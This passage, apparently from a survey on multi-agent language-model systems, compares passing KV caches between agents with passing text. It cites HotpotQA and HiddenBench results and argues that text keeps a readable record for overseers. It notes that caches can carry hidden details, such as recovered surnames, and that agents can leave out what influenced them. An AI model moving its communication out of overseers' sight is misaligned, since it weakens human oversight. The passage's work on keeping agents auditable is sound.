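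The case for passing caches is strongest when an agent reads something before anyone knows what to ask about it. A cache can retain details that matter later but that a written summary may leave out. Chen and colleagues tested this on HotpotQA with two agents that each read one of the necessary documents and a third that later received the question. The third agent's answer exactly matched the correct one in 56.0% of cases when it received translated caches and in 23.8% when it received the documents as text. However, the translator had been trained on this task, and a single model that read the question and all the documents together scored only 35.9%, so the gap cannot be attributed only to passing caches instead of text.

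Forwarding the original text is often a good alternative to passing caches. In Brito and Baquero's HiddenBench test, a single model that read all the evidence took 0.7 seconds, while groups of agents took 2.4 seconds when they passed caches and 3.0 seconds when they passed text. The single model gave fewer exact answers than the agents that passed caches (27.7% compared with 33.8%), but it relied only on readable text.

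The results on when caches help support keeping text. On benchmarks that the receiver mostly solved alone, Cheng and colleagues found almost no benefit from the sender's specific reasoning, so an operator who replaced text with caches on such tasks would lose a readable record and gain little. Caches clearly carried information when the sender knew something the receiver did not, but that is also when an overseer most needs to know what the sender passed on. Text can be an incomplete record because an agent can leave out what influenced it, but a reader can at least compare it with the evidence and with what the agents did.

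An operator could have each agent write its message as text and then pass on the cache of that text, so that the receiver skips prefill and the log contains the message. Writing the message would still take much of the time that LatentMAS saves. The log would also need the sender's full prompt, because cached entries can carry details from earlier text that are not in the message, as Ikeda and colleagues showed by recovering surnames. With the prompt and the message both logged, a reviewer could recompute the cache and check that it matches what the receiver got.
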